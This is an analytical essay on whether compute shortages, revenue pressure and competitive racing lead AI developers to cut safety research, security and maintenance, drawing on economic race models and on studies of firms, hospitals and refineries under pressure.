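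Companies protected research in the later financial crisis too. Brown and Petersen, in *Which Investments Do Firms Protect?*, found that firms with R&D typically cut fixed investment, such as buildings and machines, far more severely than R&D. They drew on cash reserves to keep research going, and some seem to have let their fixed assets shrink. Stein expected roughly the opposite, because investors can easily see buildings, while research looks more like a running cost. An AI developer that behaved like these firms would keep its researchers but delay its data centres, which could prolong the shortage of chips.

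Gao and Zhao (2017), in *R&D Dynamics and Corporate Cash*, built a model that combines several explanations for why innovative firms hold so much cash, and found that the cost of adjusting R&D had a relatively small effect. Limits on outside finance, competition and the spread of knowledge between firms mattered more. Companies may therefore hold cash mainly for other reasons and use it to steady their research budgets when they have to.

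### What money can't protect

A developer can save cash in a good year to spend in a bad one, but it can't store unused chip-hours for a shortage. If it keeps spare chips instead, it pays for them while they sit idle, and once demand jumps it can earn money by using them to serve customers.

Suppose a safety team spends $50 million on salaries and uses 20 million chip-hours a year, and managers give half of its chips to customers for six months. With enough cash, the company can keep paying every researcher, but the team still loses 5 million chip-hours of experiments. In the meantime, its members can work on theory, study smaller models and write up old results. When more chips arrive, they can resume the postponed experiments at once, whereas a company that had dismissed them would have to rebuild the team. Cash therefore preserves the ability to do the research later, which is very useful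 as long as the shortage ends.

A rich developer can also outbid others for chips, as Anthropic has done with short-term compute. But a company that pays a premium to loosen its customers' usage limits may be reluctant to give those chips to researchers.

Money helps chip design, which needs little compute, more than it helps work that needs a lot. Its effect on security is somewhere in between, because a developer can hire more security engineers, but they need time to learn its systems.

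### Commercial success as a way to fund safety

Anthropic makes its own version of the argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave. The company says commercial success lets it do research on the most advanced models and have more influence on policy and industry norms. It also acknowledges that success brings competitive pressure, and that it must be willing to give up that success when its mission requires it.

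The claim about research is plausible, because a laboratory without money can't train such models and may not get full access to anyone else's. But safety research can gain compute even as its share of the total falls, and whether the gain is enough depends on how quickly the risks grow. Influence is harder to measure. A government may listen to a successful developer because the developer understands the technology, but that developer will also have more to lose from strict rules.

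Anthropic's legal structure gives managers some freedom to spend on safety. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and a company set up by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force a cut in safety research. However, these arrangements don't set how much the company must spend on that research. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

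Growth has also left Anthropic with bills it can pay only by growing further. Kahn puts its cloud contracts alone at $475 billion or more. In June 2026, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic states in the prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. Its $131 billion would cover long-term research for years but less than a third of the cloud contracts. If sales fell short, managers would have to cut spending that the company had not already committed to.

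### Revenue as OpenAI's "north star"

OpenAI came under this kind of pressure in late 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that on December 3 Brockman sent staff a memo that made revenue the company's "north star" as it prepared to go public in 2027. He asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it. He wrote that most projects should aim for about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

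The new measure is "time-discounted revenue", which converts a company's expected future revenue into its value today. Discounting alone would hardly discourage longer projects. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, $100 of revenue two years away counts as $83, and $100 six months away counts as $95. The rate would have to exceed 59 per cent before a project that earned $200 in two years ranked below one that earned $100 in six months. The advice to plan for six months is therefore much more restrictive than the measure. The larger problem for a lot of safety research is that nobody can say how much revenue it will bring in.

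Brockman did make exceptions. OpenAI would continue to invest in long-term projects such as using AI to develop drugs, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. It would also keep its general reasoning models at the frontier, because it expected them to be its main source of revenue over the next two years. Neither example is safety research, though a memo about revenue would be unlikely to discuss a safety budget. Brockman also told staff to resist any pressure that interfered with the company's mission.

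OpenAI's problem was a lack of revenue and cash, not more customers than it could serve. Its annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20 per cent below target, and it expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It was also struggling to complete a funding round it had already cut from $30 billion to $20 billion. The memo is therefore poor evidence of how a compute shortage affects long-term work, and better evidence of what can happen to work that depends on growth when growth stalls.

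Yildirim reports that in September Altman had said OpenAI was delaying its share sale so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Researchers have studied how a stock-market listing changes what companies invent, but OpenAI was still private when Brockman wrote his memo. He told staff to prepare because investors would soon be examining the company's business figures more closely.

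## The view that rivalry decides what is protected

Some people think a developer protects whatever work keeps it ahead of its rivals, however slow or expensive that work is. They would expect the exception that OpenAI made for its general reasoning models in December 2026. They think safety research gets little investment mainly because much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people, and that a shortage of compute makes only a small difference.

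Developers' heavy spending on capability research during shortages fits this view, as does their need to recover large investments. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years and points out that developers must outpace their competitors to profit from it.

### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose a safety experiment uses 10,000 chip-hours and lowers the chance of a serious accident by 0.01 percentage points. The accident would do $5 billion of damage, so the experiment is worth $500,000 to the world, or $50 per chip-hour. But if the developer would bear only $80 million of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the experiment is worth $8,000 to the company, or $0.80 per chip-hour.

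In the earlier example, a chip-hour costs the company $1 when more chips are available and $3 in lost sales during a shortage. The company turns this experiment down in both cases. The shortage changes its decision only about experiments it values at between $1 and $3 per chip-hour. If most neglected safety research is worth less than $1 per chip-hour to the company, new data centres won't lead it to do that research.

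### A race that careless teams can win

The desire to win can make developers careless even when a disaster would harm them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

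A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. In return, it runs an extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

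s = μ / (e × n)

(or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1). Twice as many teams, or twice as much enmity, halves the safety level.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety, s, depends on its lead, Δ, and on the enmity between the teams, e. The second team can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to catch up as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

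Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely. So does more information, because teams that know they are close cut their precautions to stay in front. But if teams know only their own capability, adding rivals can make a disaster less likely, because only the weaker teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak. For example, when μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two such teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. When both μ and enmity are low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability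 than only their own.

The teams in this model neglect safety even though no resource is scarce. If they know each other's capabilities, a shortage that sets them all back equally doesn't change how careful the leader is. A shortage that mainly hurts the second team widens the lead and makes the leader more careful.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds scarce resources to the analysis of rivalry. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so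 AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic. If the runner-up could earn nearly as much as the winner, firms would have less reason to hurry.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to a firm, a catastrophe would cost it $300 billion, and there is a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. The winner can expect to gain $70 billion and lose $90 billion, a net loss of $20 billion. A firm that drops out still expects to lose the $90 billion, so it does better by trying to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also argues that a catastrophe shared by all the racers does not affect any one firm's decision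 to race. This could explain why some company leaders call for slower development while investing billions in speeding it up.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the same critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. Ending the compute shortage could therefore help or harm safety, depending on how many firms are competing.

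Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers who hurry both because they want to win a prize and because they ignore the risk to one another. Each accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Acting together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. The wish to win the prize accounts for 0.075 of the difference, and ignoring risk to the other developers accounts for 0.005.

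However, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that developers would put half their compute into capability research, and the breakdown largely follows from that assumption. With a lower risk of catastrophe, the externality matters relatively more. The model also gives developers no benefit from serving customers. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the developers raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent and leave no compute for customers. Real developers need the revenue, so they probably couldn't offset a safety rule so fully.

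### Whether cheaper compute buys more safety

A shortage makes compute more expensive, and new data centres make it cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what a change in price does to safety. Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Performance p and safety s are

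p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α / p^θ

Xp and Xs are the amounts of compute, A and B measure how productive the developer is, and β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to compute. The number s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

If a developer doubles both amounts of compute, s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of disaster is initially 10 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the doubling lowers that chance to 8.5 per cent. If θ is 1.5, it raises the chance to 11.7 per cent, even though the safety researchers have twice as much compute.

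Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose their spending in competition with each other. Cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but they didn't prove it. Above the threshold, a shortage makes AI safer, because expensive compute holds back performance more than safety. They think a considerable conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, but it is unknown whether the conflict is large enough to cross the threshold.

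Their equations also imply that identical developers put a smaller share of their compute into safety research as systems become safer, because an extra chip-hour of that research then prevents less harm. A falling share is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it seems.

### Evidence that rivals rush

The best measurements come from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists competing to publish a protein's structure first. They used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how often its structure would be cited. Projects ranked near the top for predicted citations were 60 per cent more likely to involve a race than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

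The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that the difficulty of studying important proteins does not fully explain it. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment, scientists who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Later work on the same proteins recovered most of the lost quality, at a typical cost of about $120,000 per structure. An AI developer may not be able to make up for poor testing later if the model has already caused serious harm.

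Games provide weaker evidence. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which a safe step moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Each unsafe step raises the risk that the player will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with a race of this kind, in which players tended to copy their rival's last step. They took fewer unsafe steps when the risk to themselves was highest, although the size of this effect was uncertain. Risking points in a game is very different from risking a company's future, but the copying fits the idea that carelessness at one developer can lead to carelessness at others.

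### Why a developer might still be careful

Safety can give a developer an advantage over rivals when buyers demand it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. In such a market, θ is low or even negative, but exploratory safety research would still gain little.

Legal liability could make the developer that causes harm pay for it, so the loss would begin to affect its decision. Insurers would then have a reason to charge careless developers more. But a developer can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance, so others would still bear part of the loss from the worst accidents.

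Developers may also care about the outcome for its own sake. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that rivals find it easier to slow down if they take some of society's losses into account. However, a developer that cares about safety may be especially afraid of a careless rival, and this fear corresponds to high enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic argued in its revised safety policy of February 2026 that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

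It is unclear how much one careful developer can reduce risk by acting alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm makes a credible commitment to safety, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's example, one of three developers cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all three, and the other two respond by reducing theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. This achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a rule for all three would bring.

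A secure lead is a better reason to expect caution. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes every precaution once its lead is as large as its rivals' enmity. Jensen and colleagues find that if one developer can buy compute cheaply enough, its rivals can't compete and it can make a disaster very unlikely. A smaller advantage may make everyone less safe. A shortage could give either kind of advantage to a developer that had reserved chips before its rivals.

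Even firms that care only about profit may slow down when the danger is great. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading model gets further ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist. Firms find restraint harder when they can hide new capabilities, because each can build a lead before the other responds. More information therefore helps in this model, but it usually makes things worse in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose their safety level only once.

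### What the three views predict

These predictions are inferences from the arguments for each view.

| Work | Period | Demand pushes it out | Growth pays for it | Rivalry decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | Shortage | Falls | Holds steady | Stays about as low as before |
| | Easing | Rises | Rises if revenue is growing | Stays low |
| Custom chips | Shortage | Lose engineers to urgent work | Speed up, because saving compute is worth more | Speed up if they offer an edge over rivals |
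| | Easing | Regain engineers | Become less urgent | Continue if rivals build their own |
| Security | Shortage | Loses preventive work | Improves where customers ask for it | Protects what rivals could copy |
| | Easing | Catches up on postponed repairs | Keeps improving with new contracts | Changes little |
| Product lines | Shortage | Shrink to those that earn most now | Mostly survive | Survive where a rival competes |
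| | Easing | Expand again | Expand with revenue | Follow rivals' launches |

The biggest difference is whether new capacity raises the share of chips that goes to safety research. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips gives safety research 5 per cent of them before a shortage and 3 per cent during it. If the developer then doubles its chips and the share returns to 5 per cent, the safety team has 10,000 chips, and the shortage probably caused the earlier cut. If the share stays at 3 per cent, the team has 6,000 chips, more than the 5,000 it had before the shortage, but the developer has used almost all the new capacity for other work.

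If research's share of computing capacity stayed low, that would support the rivalry view, though it could also stay low because managers have grown used to neglecting research. A rise would be hard to interpret if a regulator had just imposed a minimum, or if the developer had pulled far enough ahead of its rivals to be careful.

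## What firms in other industries cut under pressure

AI developers have been short of compute only since about 2023, but researchers have studied factories, hospitals and banks through difficult periods for decades. The older evidence mixes companies that were about to miss a profit target or were short of cash with companies that had more customers than they could serve, and only the last kind of pressure resembles a compute shortage.

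What a company gains by cutting depends on the kind of pressure it faces. When profit is too low, cancelling an advertising campaign helps as much as cancelling a repair that costs the same. But cancelling the campaign doesn't free any beds in a full hospital. Excess demand therefore threatens work that uses beds, machines or the time of busy staff, and mostly spares work that needs only money.

### When profits are about to fall short

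Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them in late 2003. They asked what each company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Among the 312 companies that were clearly public, 79.9 per cent would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3 per cent would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 7.9 per cent would change an accounting assumption.

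Executives also judged a hypothetical project that would return 16 per cent, at a company whose cost of capital was 12 per cent. Analysts expected the company to earn $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project lowers earnings by ten cents in every row, so the drop from 80 to 59 per cent comes from the forecast. But executives were least willing to approve the project in the last row, where they had already missed the forecast by 50 cents. Executives who cared only about the forecast would have approved it readily there, which suggests that a bad quarter makes them reluctant to spend on anything.

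Technology companies were more willing to cut than others. Executives at 90 per cent of them said they would reduce discretionary spending, and executives at 72 per cent said they would delay a project. Fast-growing and slow-growing companies gave similar answers. The few dozen private companies in the survey were at least as willing to cut discretionary spending as the public ones, so the stock market can't be the only reason companies make these cuts.

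About one in ten executives who received the survey responded, and they described what they might do rather than what they had done. The question also grouped R&D, advertising and maintenance together, so the answers don't show which an executive would cut first. Companies may cut R&D less than the survey implies. Brown and Petersen found that firms protected it during the financial crisis and cut spending on buildings and machines instead.

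Graham and colleagues also interviewed 20 executives, and 18 acknowledged a trade-off between delivering earnings and making the best long-run decisions. They were more inclined to accept a long-run project when the company was doing well, because the company would meet its earnings target anyway. This supports the view that growth lets companies fund long-term work, at least when their investors care most about profit.

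### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Worker safety is a useful comparison for AI safety research and security because success in all three means a year without incidents. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or barely beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group should contain more companies that strained to meet the forecast. The data included 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces at 868 firms between 2002 and 2011.

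Injury rates were about 12 per cent higher at the companies that just met their financial benchmarks. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that one worker in 24 was injured each year at these companies, compared with one in 27 at the others. In a workforce of 10,000, that is about 46 more injuries a year.

Injuries rose with cuts to discretionary spending, which may have included training and oversight. They also rose with output per employee, as people worked faster or longer. Part of the harm from profit pressure may therefore come from overloading staff, which could also happen at a profitable company with too many orders.

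Caskey and Ozel's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), reports that the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, someone outside management could make neglecting safety expensive for the company.

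Caskey and Ozel had no data on what companies spent on safety, and companies that land just above a forecast may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Analysts may make managers more careful in general but still tempt them to cut corners on safety when a forecast is just within reach.

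### Innovation after a company sells shares

A stock-market listing brings in money and exposes a company to investors who watch its quarterly results. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied how this affects research. He compared companies that filed to sell shares and went ahead with companies that filed and then withdrew. Comparing public companies with private ones would have been misleading, because companies tend to list at a particular stage of their growth.

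Companies that withdraw their filings might be weaker to begin with, so he used changes in the NASDAQ index in the two months after each filing. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its future inventions. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reports that almost a third of the withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble collapsed.

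The average quality of patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 per cent in the five years after listing. Companies that stayed private continued as before. (In an earlier draft, Bernstein (2011) estimated a 50 per cent decline.)

These companies probably didn't lack research money after listing, because the listing had just brought in new capital. Many skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new inventors and acquired innovations from outside, so their total stock of new technology may have fallen much less than 40 per cent. Patents are a poor measure of exploratory safety research, since much of its output is published papers and internal methods. Still, the result suggests that a share sale may not secure a developer's long-term research, because the researchers may leave even if the budget survives.

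### Companies short of cash

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied injuries at 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries rose by 5.6 per cent the following year. Injuries were not similarly related to debt the company took on later, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the debt.

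Debt and injuries could still share a cause, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that raised or lowered some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared workplaces at these companies with similar workplaces at other companies.

| Event | Companies affected | Injuries for one standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
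| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when the comparison stays within an industry |
| Credit freeze, 2007–2008 | Those with large debts falling due lost cash | 11.9% more with less cash | The two groups already had different injury trends |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–2009 | Oil producers gained when the price rose | 8.4% fewer with more cash, at their non-oil workplaces | Only 19 companies |

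One standard deviation of cash flow is almost 15 per cent of a company's assets, far more than these events typically provided. The tax holiday reduced injuries by only about 2.4 per cent, and the larger figure depends on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the cash. However, all three results are in the same direction, and they are nearly independent tests because a company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others.

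Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to evaluate. It includes replacing worn parts and buying safer machines, as well as training, supervision and the time staff spend on safety committees. Most companies don't track the total, so Cohn and Wardlaw infer lower spending from increases in injuries. The cuts may not save money overall. Using many assumptions, the researchers estimate that each additional injury cost a company about $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs.

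The effect of cash was stronger at companies with more debt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also finds that ordinary employees are less safe after companies break the terms of a loan and lenders gain more control over them. An AI developer with little debt and plenty of cash should be much less exposed.

Cohn and Wardlaw mention that rapid growth could also explain their results, a possibility that bears directly on AI developers. A fast-growing company may have more injuries because its staff are new and overworked, and growth also uses up cash. A researcher could then mistake the effect of excess demand for that of a cash shortage. Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its industry, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

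### Budget cuts at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". It wanted regulators to make oil and chemical companies assess how mergers, reorganisations, downsizing and budget cuts affect safety.

Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said BP had cut fixed costs by 25 per cent between 1998 and 2000, and that this had harmed maintenance spending and infrastructure at the refinery (Oil & Gas Journal, *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*). The Board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), also describes cuts to training, with the central training department shrinking from 28 people to eight. Operators had no simulator for practising rare and dangerous procedures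 such as starting up a unit, and the explosion happened during a start-up.

BP agreed that the accident was preventable but told the journal it didn't understand the basis for some of the Board's comments. Investigators studied this refinery because it had exploded. Other refineries may have made similar cuts without a disaster, and one case can't show how much the cuts raised the risk.

The refinery's managers were short of money because head office had set a target, not because BP as a whole was running out of it. A budget limit has much the same effect on a maintenance department whatever the reason for it. The largest cuts ended about five years before the explosion, so a manager who judged them by the accident record in 2001 or 2002 could have concluded that they were safe.

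### Hospitals with too many patients

Hospitals are a closer match to a developer short of computing capacity, because patients keep arriving when the wards are full and the hospital can't quickly add trained staff. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) uses hospital records to study heart and chest surgery and the staff who move patients between departments.

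*Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* reports that people worked faster as their load rose. With 10 per cent more load, surgery patients went home two days earlier, and with 20 per cent more, transport staff finished each trip 30 seconds sooner. But long periods of heavy load slowed the service down. In surgery, a 10 per cent increase in this overwork was associated with a 2 per cent increase in the likelihood of death.

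The early gain and later loss fit the capability trap, although Kc and Terwiesch studied tired staff, not neglected equipment. They did not assign patients at random, so those who came during busy periods may have been sicker in ways the records missed. They also couldn't identify which steps the staff shortened or skipped. Some patients who left two days earlier may otherwise have stayed longer than they needed to.

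*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later study, finds that as a hospital fills, patients' stays first lengthen, then shorten as staff work faster, and lengthen again once staff can't speed up any further. It estimates that flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals in its sample up to $138 million over 23 months. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is renting compute for short periods, which is possible only when a supplier has some available.

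Overloaded people may even neglect work that earns their employer money. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, examined the trauma department of a large city hospital. Patients classified as "high-severity" brought in 27.8 per cent more on average, but the hospital classified fewer patients this way when the doctor discharging them was busy. Powell and colleagues attribute the difference to less careful paperwork. Patients needed the doctor's attention at once, while the payment came later and went to the hospital. Engineers under pressure may well neglect documentation too, especially when it brings in no revenue.

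### A bank that got used to being rushed

In 2001 the management researchers Rogelio Oliva and John Sterman examined a consumer-lending centre at a major British bank. They used interviews, observation and the centre's records to model how it handled customers when demand exceeded capacity. In the model, a temporary shortage of capacity led to permanently lower service standards and lost revenue.

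Suppose, for example, that a centre receives 100 loan applications a day and spends an hour on each. Applications rise by 25 per cent for three months, and the staff cope by cutting the time per application to 48 minutes. When applications fall back to 100, the staff have come to see 48 minutes as normal, so the work takes 80 staff hours a day instead of 100. Managers see 20 spare hours and reduce the staff to match. If applications then rise by 25 per cent again, the remaining staff have about 38 minutes for each one.

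In this example, the standard falls without anyone deciding to lower it. Measured productivity rises by a quarter after the first surge, and the losses come later, when customers borrow less or go elsewhere. A manager looking at the records would find it hard to tell whether a centre had become efficient or careless.

The evidence comes from one centre, and the long-run result depends on a model whose decision rules Oliva and Sterman estimated from that centre's data. The bank could have noticed the decline and hired more people. Still, the study is the most direct evidence here against the common assurance that standards will recover by themselves once capacity catches up after a shortage.

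### LinkedIn stops adding features

LinkedIn did the opposite of what the capability trap predicts. It went public in May 2011 and was growing quickly. Hempel (2011) reported in *LinkedIn CEO Jeff Weiner talks explosive growth* that the company had quarterly revenue of $121 million and 115.8 million members, 61 per cent more members than a year earlier.

LinkedIn's site still relied on software and hardware from its early years, and it sometimes broke down when engineers added several features at once. According to *Inside the Coding Freeze That Saved LinkedIn* (2013), hundreds of engineers spent the months after the share sale struggling to keep it running. In November 2011 Kevin Scott, the head of engineering, stopped work on new features so that they could rebuild the underlying systems. Brikman (2014), a former LinkedIn engineer, gives the same date for the project, called Inversion,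 in his timeline of the company.

LinkedIn's freeze lasted about two months, while investors were watching the newly listed company closely. Afterwards the company could change its site much more often. In *How LinkedIn's Project Inversion Saved the Company*, pacopico notes that the constant changes annoyed some users.

LinkedIn is one of the better comparisons for an AI developer because it had growing demand, new capital and too little engineering time. Its managers paused work on new features to do maintenance, despite scrutiny from new shareholders. They did this only after the site had begun to fail and the engineers were exhausted. By then every employee could see the harm from waiting, and the benefit of maintenance was only months away. Microsoft similarly halted development in 2002 to work on security.

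The LinkedIn story also comes from a company that survived. Magazines are less likely to cover businesses that froze their products and lost customers to a rival, so LinkedIn's example shows that managers can escape the trap, but not how often they do.

### Which spending goes first

Firms under pressure seem most likely to cut upkeep and prevention first. Both declined under all three kinds of pressure, while the evidence about early-stage projects is less consistent.

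| Spending | Profit pressure | Cash shortage | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Executives would cut it | Cut at Texas City | LinkedIn postponed it until the site was failing |
| Training and supervision | Probably cut, judging by injuries | Cut at Texas City | Not measured |
| Prevention and careful work | More injuries | More injuries | More deaths after long overwork, poorer paperwork, less time for bank customers |
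| Early-stage projects | Executives would delay them | R&D mostly protected in the financial crisis | LinkedIn froze new features |

Early-stage projects may fare better than maintenance and prevention because they have identifiable staff and a sponsor who will object to cuts. Maintenance and prevention consist of hundreds of small tasks, and people can skip any one of them without asking permission. Work that promises to relieve the shortage itself, as LinkedIn's rebuild and Google's first custom chip did, has a further advantage.

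Preventive security hardening is also a long series of small repairs, so it closely resembles the maintenance in these studies. The evidence from other industries is weaker for exploratory safety research. The nearest comparisons are the new projects that executives said they would delay and the patents that Bernstein counted, and neither is research meant mainly to prevent harm.

LinkedIn's managers stopped adding features and invested in long-term work when neglecting it began to disrupt the product, which neglecting safety research may never do. The freeze doesn't fit any of the three views neatly. Managers who always put urgent demand first would have kept adding features, and managers driven by rivalry would have been afraid to stop while competitors carried on.

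### When the company has plenty of money

The findings about cash shortages apply least to a developer with as much cash as Anthropic had in 2026. They would apply more if revenue stopped growing, because compute contracts require fixed payments, as debt does. The findings about profit pressure also apply poorly as long as investors judge a developer by its revenue growth.

Money alone gave these firms only limited protection. BP could have afforded more maintenance. The companies in Bernstein's study had just raised capital, as had LinkedIn, whose engineers still spent months patching old systems. A rich company can hire more people, but in a shortage the staff who would train them have the least time to spare.

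The hospitals and the bank were short of staff time, whereas an AI developer is short of chips. A nurse with too many patients gives each of them a little less time without needing a manager's approval. Chips can't absorb extra work this way for long. When all of them are busy, someone has to move chips from research to customers or leave customers waiting, and the scheduling software records what happened. The gradual erosion at the bank is therefore a better guide to what happens to a developer's engineers than to what happens to its compute.

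The people who review what monitoring systems flag could also end up with less time for each case. Suppose 20 reviewers check 400 suspicious actions by AI agents in an eight-hour day, which gives them 24 minutes for each. If customers use the agents twice as much, the number of suspicious actions doubles too, and the company doesn't hire more reviewers, they have 12 minutes. This would happen even though the company hasn't cut its monitoring budget and may have raised the share of its compute that goes to monitoring.

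## What happened to safety research and testing

AI developers publish little about how they divide their compute, but company accounts and outside estimates roughly indicate the largest shares. People familiar with one of OpenAI's safety teams have also described how much compute it received.

### Where the compute went

OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Gan cites. This fall is consistent with customers pushing research aside, but OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled during 2025, so its researchers probably ended up with about twice as much compute as before.

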